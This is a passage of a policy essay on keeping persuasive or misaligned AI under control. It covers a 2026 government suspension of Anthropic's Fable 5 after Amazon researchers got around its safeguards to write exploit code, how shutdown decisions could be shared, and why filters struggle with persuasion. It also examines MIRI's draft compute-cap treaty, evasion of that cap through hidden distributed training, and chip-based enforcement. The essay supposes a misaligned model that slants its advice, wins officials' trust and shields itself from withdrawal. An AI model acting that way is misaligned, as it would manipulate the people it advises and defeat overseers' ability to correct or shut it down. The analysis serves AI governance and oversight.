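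The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

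Neither had been used before to control access to a hosted model. Three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after publication, is more doubtful. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, so this is hard to call a release of the technology. Mayer Brown also points to three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, under which remote use of cloud software did not count as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

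The government's concern was hacking. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had found a way around Mythos's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. None of these accounts gives persuasion as a reason for the order.

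At first, every customer lost access to both models. On 26 June the department allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the second letter, which also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, to users the government trusted. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for everyone the next day with a new filter against the method Amazon had found.

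| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | US Commerce Department |
| Public reason | A newer model | Few remaining users, better replacements | Risk of hacking |
| Time since release | 15 months | 21 months | 3 days |
| Notice | None | 15 days | About 90 minutes |
| Outcome | Back for paying users within 5 days | Permanent in ChatGPT | Fully offline for 14 days; Fable back after 18 |

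The June withdrawal was quick partly because an outside authority ordered it. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it. If a persuasive model won over a company's managers, a regulator with this power could still have it switched off. The withdrawn model was also only three days old, so few people could have become attached to it or reliant on it.

However, export law is poorly suited to stopping an AI system from persuading people. The order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A company that checked its users' citizenship could have obeyed the same order and kept serving American voters and officials, the people an AI system would most need to influence to gain power in the United States.

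### Who gives the order

A hosted model is technically easy to withdraw, but somebody has to decide to do it. That person may use the model every day, like it, or have based their view of its dangers partly on its answers. The protests over GPT-4o came from the public, but executives, engineers and government officials use these models too.

The officials who acted in June had little reason to be attached to Anthropic's models, which were new, and the Pentagon was already in a dispute with the company. A government that had taken a model's advice for years would have more reason to be attached to it, and might also depend on it in practical ways. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss in June weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. That kind of harm gives an honest official a reason to bring a model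 back even if nobody has been manipulated.

The number of people who must agree also matters. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). A small, fast process gives a persuader few people to influence and little time to do it, but it is also easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that any power to restrict a model should come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

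Those checks need not slow down the shutdown itself. Suppose five people share the decision, and each has a 10% chance of being under the model's influence. If all five must agree to switch the model off, there is a 41% chance that at least one is compromised and can block the decision. If any one of them can suspend it, suspension can be blocked only if all five are compromised, which has a 0.001% chance. The real chance of all five being compromised would be higher, since they might use the same assistant and talk to one another. The comparison still favours letting several bodies suspend a model independently and requiring a slower, joint decision to restore it. Any of these bodies could suspend a harmless model for political reasons, so the joint review would have to follow promptly.

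Acting before a model has an audience would be easier still. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a wider launch. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used the model by then, so hardly anyone would have missed it if it had been withheld. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, explains that by mid-October the administration had not published its framework for vetting new models, so the public couldn't tell which models it covers. The public also cannot know whether a model's persuasiveness would be grounds for delaying its release.

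### One model, two levels of access

A company can also restrict part of what a model does instead of withdrawing it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to approved partners. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* describes a pool of roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its launch announcement says that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

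Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous. Fable's classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and many borderline ones that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. When the classifier added after the June order blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

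Anthropic's descriptions of what separates Fable from Mythos don't mention persuasion. The Usage Policy bans influence campaigns, but the ban doesn't make Fable any less persuasive than Mythos. The same approach would be hard to extend to persuasion, as the following examples show.

| | Cybersecurity | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Fix an ordinary bug | Explain what a new law does |
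| Ambiguous | Look for security flaws in a program | Write a letter to win over a sceptical voter |
| Harmful | Build a chain of software exploits | Write the same letter, to send under thousands of invented names |

A request to build a chain of exploits is suspicious whoever sends it. But two letters to a voter may be identical, and whether one is harmful depends on who sends it, how many people receive it, and whether the sender is honest about who they are. A classifier that reads only one conversation usually has none of this information.

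The ambiguous category also matters much more to ordinary users in persuasion than in security. Most people never ask a model to look for security flaws, so Anthropic can block such requests and still have a useful product, but it admits that the new classifier interferes more often with routine coding. A comparable margin for persuasion would cover job applications, advertisements, charity appeals, school essays and a large share of questions about politics.

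Even an accurate filter for covert persuasion campaigns would mostly block honest people, because such campaigns would be a tiny fraction of all persuasive writing. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day for help with persuasion, and one in 10,000 comes from a covert campaign. A filter that caught 90% of those and flagged only 1% of the others would block 900 covert requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocked would be covert. Filters for hacking have the same problem in principle, but developers can tolerate more false alarms when the blocked category is small.

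Persuasion safeguards are also harder to test than safeguards against writing exploits. Anthropic could check Amazon's report by giving the same task to other models, and found that at least eight could write the same exploit. It could then measure how often the new classifier blocks Amazon's method, which is more than 99% of the time. Testing whether a safeguard had made a model less persuasive would require an experiment on people.

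Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. One of the scale's four criteria is how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do. A bypass that unlocked persuasive writing would look minor by that measure, because weaker models are nearly as persuasive in a single conversation. That judgement would be reasonable for one human operator, who could use another model, but it would leave out the danger of a model that already has an audience.

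All these filters also work best against misuse by the user. If a misaligned model slanted its answers to innocent questions, a classifier that checks replies might catch an obvious lie but would probably miss a true but selective answer. Comparing many answers would work better, if the company keeps its records long enough. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable, which would help its staff find a burst of misuse. They would need much older records to detect a model that had spent two years winning a minister's trust as an adviser.

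If the persuasive version were limited to trusted organisations, it would be hard to agree on which ones. Giving Mythos to a power company helps it defend the grid, but no group would be as uncontroversial a choice to receive the most persuasive model. The Center for American Progress worries that a government could secretly give one American party's national committee early access to a new model and deny it to the other's. If that model were unusually persuasive, early access could help decide who governs. For persuasion, it would be better to impose the same limits on everyone than to give some groups privileged access.

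### What stays after the model is gone

Withdrawing a persuasive model doesn't undo the beliefs it has already produced. Most of the change in belief in the UK experiments wore off over time, so withdrawing a model early could still help a lot by stopping it from renewing that change. Withdrawal would help less if the model had already persuaded someone to sign a contract, appoint an ally or hand a system over to automated control, because those decisions remain in force until someone reverses them.

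A group can also sustain its members' beliefs without the model. The Keep4o campaign is a mild example. About 11% of the posts Wu could classify were about collective action, such as petitions and efforts to attract attention, and posting stayed high for some time after the final retirement. The group had formed around a product its members missed, and by then it had little effect on OpenAI. A group that a misaligned model had deliberately brought together might have money, a political programme and officials among its members, and it would still have all of these after the model was withdrawn.

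Some attachments can also move to the next model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that members mourned the loss of GPT-4o, but that some had recreated their companion on GPT-5. That is good for those users if the new model is safe. But if the developer trained it in much the same way without finding the original fault, the new model could have the same fault and would start with the trust that people had placed in the old one.

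## A proposed international cap on training compute

A cap on training compute would stop anyone from making a model that its users might later fight to keep. The strictest proposal for such a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), is a fifteen-article draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. No government has adopted it, and its drafters accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

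### What the treaty would prohibit

The draft sorts training runs by the compute they use.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
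| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the level at which European law imposes extra duties. GPT-4o's pre-training used about 38 times as much compute as the cap would allow, and the drafters estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025.

To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the work. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Smaller clusters could stay where they are, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded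 university lab.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or lets developers train them with much less compute. Without this restriction, better methods would soon make the cap useless. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Running existing models would stay legal. The drafters want people to keep the benefits of services such as ChatGPT, and they designed the inspections to detect new training.

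### Why a cap could work against every route

A cap on training compute, unlike a rule about virology or hacking, doesn't depend on correctly guessing how an AI system would take power. If today's models cannot take over, a takeover requires a more capable one, and developers make more capable models by using more compute or better methods. The treaty would limit both. If it worked, nobody would have a model that could take over, whether by attacking power grids, designing a pathogen or winning over a cabinet. The drafters do have persuasion in mind, since they mention "novel methods of psychological manipulation" among the technologies that superintelligence might enable.

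In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI says it would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until after training. This argument for a compute cap is in one respect stronger for persuasion than for hacking, because persuasion is harder to test even after training. The AI Security Institute can measure a trained model's hacking ability on a simulated network within days. Finding out whether a model could win a government's trust might take years and would require a real government. A cap that applies before training doesn't depend on that test.

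The best argument for limiting training is that it could prevent a persuasive model from being made, whereas the other controls depend on people whom such a model could influence. Persuasiveness rose only slowly with compute in the UK experiments, but that doesn't refute the argument, which assumes only that the ability to plan and run a long campaign grows with compute or better methods. This seems likely, though nobody has measured it.

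The proposal's weakest point is the assumption that a model trained under the cap would be safe. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires and calls its threshold a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right decision is to brake. If training became 3 to 60 times more efficient in the year after MIRI published the draft in November 2025, a run of 10^24 FLOP can now achieve what took between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP then. The upper figure is close to the estimated training compute of GPT-5. The treaty's technical body could lower the cap, but not indefinitely. One commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. If that is right, no cap on compute could be enforced, because a single H100 can do that much computation in about 27 hours.

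An existing model could also try to persuade the people who administer the treaty. The draft guards against this fairly well for training runs, because either country's inspectors can refuse approval. To get a more capable successor approved, a model would have to persuade inspectors from both countries. Amending the treaty also requires both governments to agree.

The same need for approval from both the United States and China is a weakness when inspectors have to search a suspected site at short notice, because a government under a model's influence could block an inspection of its own data centre. The other government would then have to rely on intelligence gathering, sanctions or, as a last resort, the cyber or military action that the draft authorises. The head of the technical body is another obvious target for persuasion, because this person alone can declare a large training run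 safe enough to exempt. The exemption stands unless one of the two governments vetoes it.

### A small persuader would remain within reach

Llama-3.1-8B, the small model in the UK experiments, took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is below the cap. Inspectors could refuse to approve a similar model, but anyone can already download Llama-3.1-8B.

Making it more persuasive would not require permission either. Fine-tuning it on 9,000 persuasive conversations takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the amount that a developer would have to report. The UK team's more effective method relied on a large scorer from OpenAI, but someone could try to build a substitute from the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B. Suppose they trained it on all 56,283 of the team's conversations, with 10,000 tokens in each. By the earlier rule of thumb, the training would take:

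56,283 × 10^4 tokens × 4.05 × 10^11 weights × 6 FLOP ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is also well below the reporting threshold. The ban on research might not apply, because the draft exempts work on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. Nobody has tested whether this scorer would work as well as OpenAI's model, but the treaty would do little to stop someone from trying.

The chip limit restricts training much more than conversation. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the training cap. Under the assumptions used earlier for mass campaigns, a small model running on them could hold roughly 75 million long conversations in one month. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters this small.

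Sixteen chips are even enough to run a very large model. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1,000 gigabytes. The remaining memory would leave little room for serving many people at once, but a persuader with a few important targets wouldn't need to serve many. Advising 1,000 senior officials, with a great deal of private planning, would take about 150 chips by the earlier estimate, or ten unmonitored clusters. The treaty treats clusters as one if they are networked to work together, but an operator could keep them separate because a conversation with a finance minister doesn't need to run on the same cluster as one with a general.

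### Large models that people already use

The treaty would protect least against an authorised model that already has many users. A company could keep offering the same assistant to a billion people, and inspectors would check only that nobody used the chips for forbidden training. The technical body may test models trained under the agreement, but the article on testing does not cover older ones.

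MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 workshop papers describes several better ways its researchers are developing to check what chips are doing. One method uses signs such as power consumption and memory use to tell training from other work, without reading anything on the chip. This protects privacy, but it also means the method couldn't distinguish slanted political advice from honest advice. Another paper shows that an inspector can rerun a model's inputs and reproduce its outputs exactly, which could reveal that a data centre had secretly swapped an approved model for a stolen one. But if the approved model were itself misaligned, this check wouldn't detect its bad advice, because the rerun would produce the same outputs.

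According to Barnett, the treaty has little to offer here because it assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous and so does not need to restrict inference. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to track even small clusters and either detect prohibited uses or ensure that chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this may prove "prohibitively difficult". Detecting prohibited uses would be even harder for persuasion, since a manipulative conversation may read like ordinary policy advice.

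The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models were safe to run. Since then, Mythos Preview has found the attack on HAWK, and GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Neither result shows that a current model could take over a country. But Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help develop a harmful successor, and it is much less obvious now than in 2025 that no such model exists.

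Governments could not easily go back, either. Weights are easy to copy, so a state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Barnett also lists society's dependence on AI, and public support for it, among the developments that could take away governments' option of restraint, and rates them difficult to reverse. The protests over GPT-4o were a small example of such dependence. A misaligned model with a large audience could encourage it deliberately.

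A cap would give researchers years to study the models in use, which they lack when a new one arrives every few months. But people would also use the same few assistants throughout those years, and if one had an undetected fault, they would have longer to come to trust it.

### Training across hidden sites

Developers might also break the cap by splitting a training run across many small clusters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that methods that need less communication between chips could make training harder to detect and models harder to shut down. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used simulations to estimate how many unmonitored sites a developer would need to break the cap within about two years, under the treaty's original definition of a cluster. Rahman is a colleague of the treaty's drafters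 at MIRI.

| Training compute to match | Unmonitored sites | Cost of hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The treaty's cap, 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion |

A model trained this way would be worse than one trained efficiently with the same compute, because each site's limited memory pushes the developer towards a model that is too small for the amount of training it gets. Rahman estimates that the operation with GPT-5's compute would yield a model no better than one from an efficient run of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 used. The estimates also far exceed anything demonstrated. The largest published run of the main kind Rahman models used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty's cap. Rahman is confident that such runs could exceed the legal thresholds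 but much less sure of the exact figures at the largest scales.

Distributed training to evade the cap would be a poor investment for a developer who only wants a persuasive chatbot. If persuasion increases with compute at the rate found in the UK experiments, going from 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP adds about two points in a single conversation. For that gain, the developer would have to spend $2.3 billion on chips and hide nearly 3,000 sites, when better models are free to download. Distributed training does threaten the treaty's main purpose, because a state might spend that much on a model with new abilities, including planning a long campaign of influence.

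MIRI responded in April, before Rahman's full paper came out. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the treaty would now also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. MIRI claimed that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper gives a smaller cost increase, roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The change would not affect the cheapest or the most expensive breach in the table, because in both cases each site already has exactly the memory the new rule allows.

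So the treaty would have to catch most of these operations by other means. People have to buy, install and repair the chips, and any of them might report the project. Rahman rates rewards for whistleblowers and a register of chips with location checks as highly effective against private groups, but against a state rates the rewards low and the register medium. Monitoring internet traffic would be nearly useless against either.

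### Enforcement built into chips

Inspectors would have less to find if chips could enforce the rules themselves. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI developers, verify their claims or restrict what they do. Several are usable now, including physical inspections, power monitoring and the billing records of cloud companies. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training from its use of power and network capacity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work.

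The tools that would help a treaty most are the least mature. One is a meter on each chip that counts its operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Another is a training record. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, and an inspector repeats parts of the run to check that they match. A third is an off-switch that stops the chip unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can easily regulate.

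The draft treaty relies on gathering chips in places that inspectors can visit, so it does not need this technology to be ready. Ansari rates this approach as feasible today, although inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If the technology is delayed, the treaty could therefore still be enforced, but enforcement would be more intrusive and expensive.

Meters and training records would do little about an AI persuader that already exists. The off-switch is more promising, because a chip without a licence can't train or run a model. If investigators traced an outside copy to particular chips, they could stop it remotely. This would work only on chips that have the switch, and today's chips, which lack it, would remain in use for years.

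Governments would also have to decide who controls the switch. Ansari notes that many states would refuse to give one authority that much power over their computing. If several governments had to agree before disabling any chips, a persuader could protect itself by winning over one of them. If every government had to renew each licence, any one government could stop the persuader by refusing, but it could also use that power to shut down a rival's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute. The second arrangement would be safer against persuasion, but few governments would probably accept it.

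### What American export controls slow

The controls now in force are much narrower than the treaty. In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain performance levels. It also limits exports of the equipment for making them. Ansari cites an assessment that these controls have been mostly successful, though some chips still reach China through other countries.

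Chinese developers could also rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to get a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented computing power abroad.

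These rules make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train large models and to serve them to many people. They could also hinder the most demanding persuasion campaigns, such as the one estimated earlier to need 25,000 chips. They would hardly affect a campaign that needs 20 chips, because that many can come from a smuggler or an old stockpile.

The rules may have a larger effect outside China. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so if Chinese laboratories release new models less often, everyone who relies on those models will wait longer for better ones. The delay does little to protect against persuasion in a single conversation. But new models have brought sudden jumps in hacking ability, so an extra six months could give defenders useful time to fix their systems.

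Unlike the treaty, export controls don't need China's consent. But they give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging domestic supply chain. If that industry grows, the United States will have less control over who can train large models, and inspectors under a later treaty will have more factories to inspect.

Export controls also don't limit the size of a model. They restrict who can get the chips, and American developers can get them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can still train a model far more persuasive than any that exists today and offer it to the American government as an adviser.
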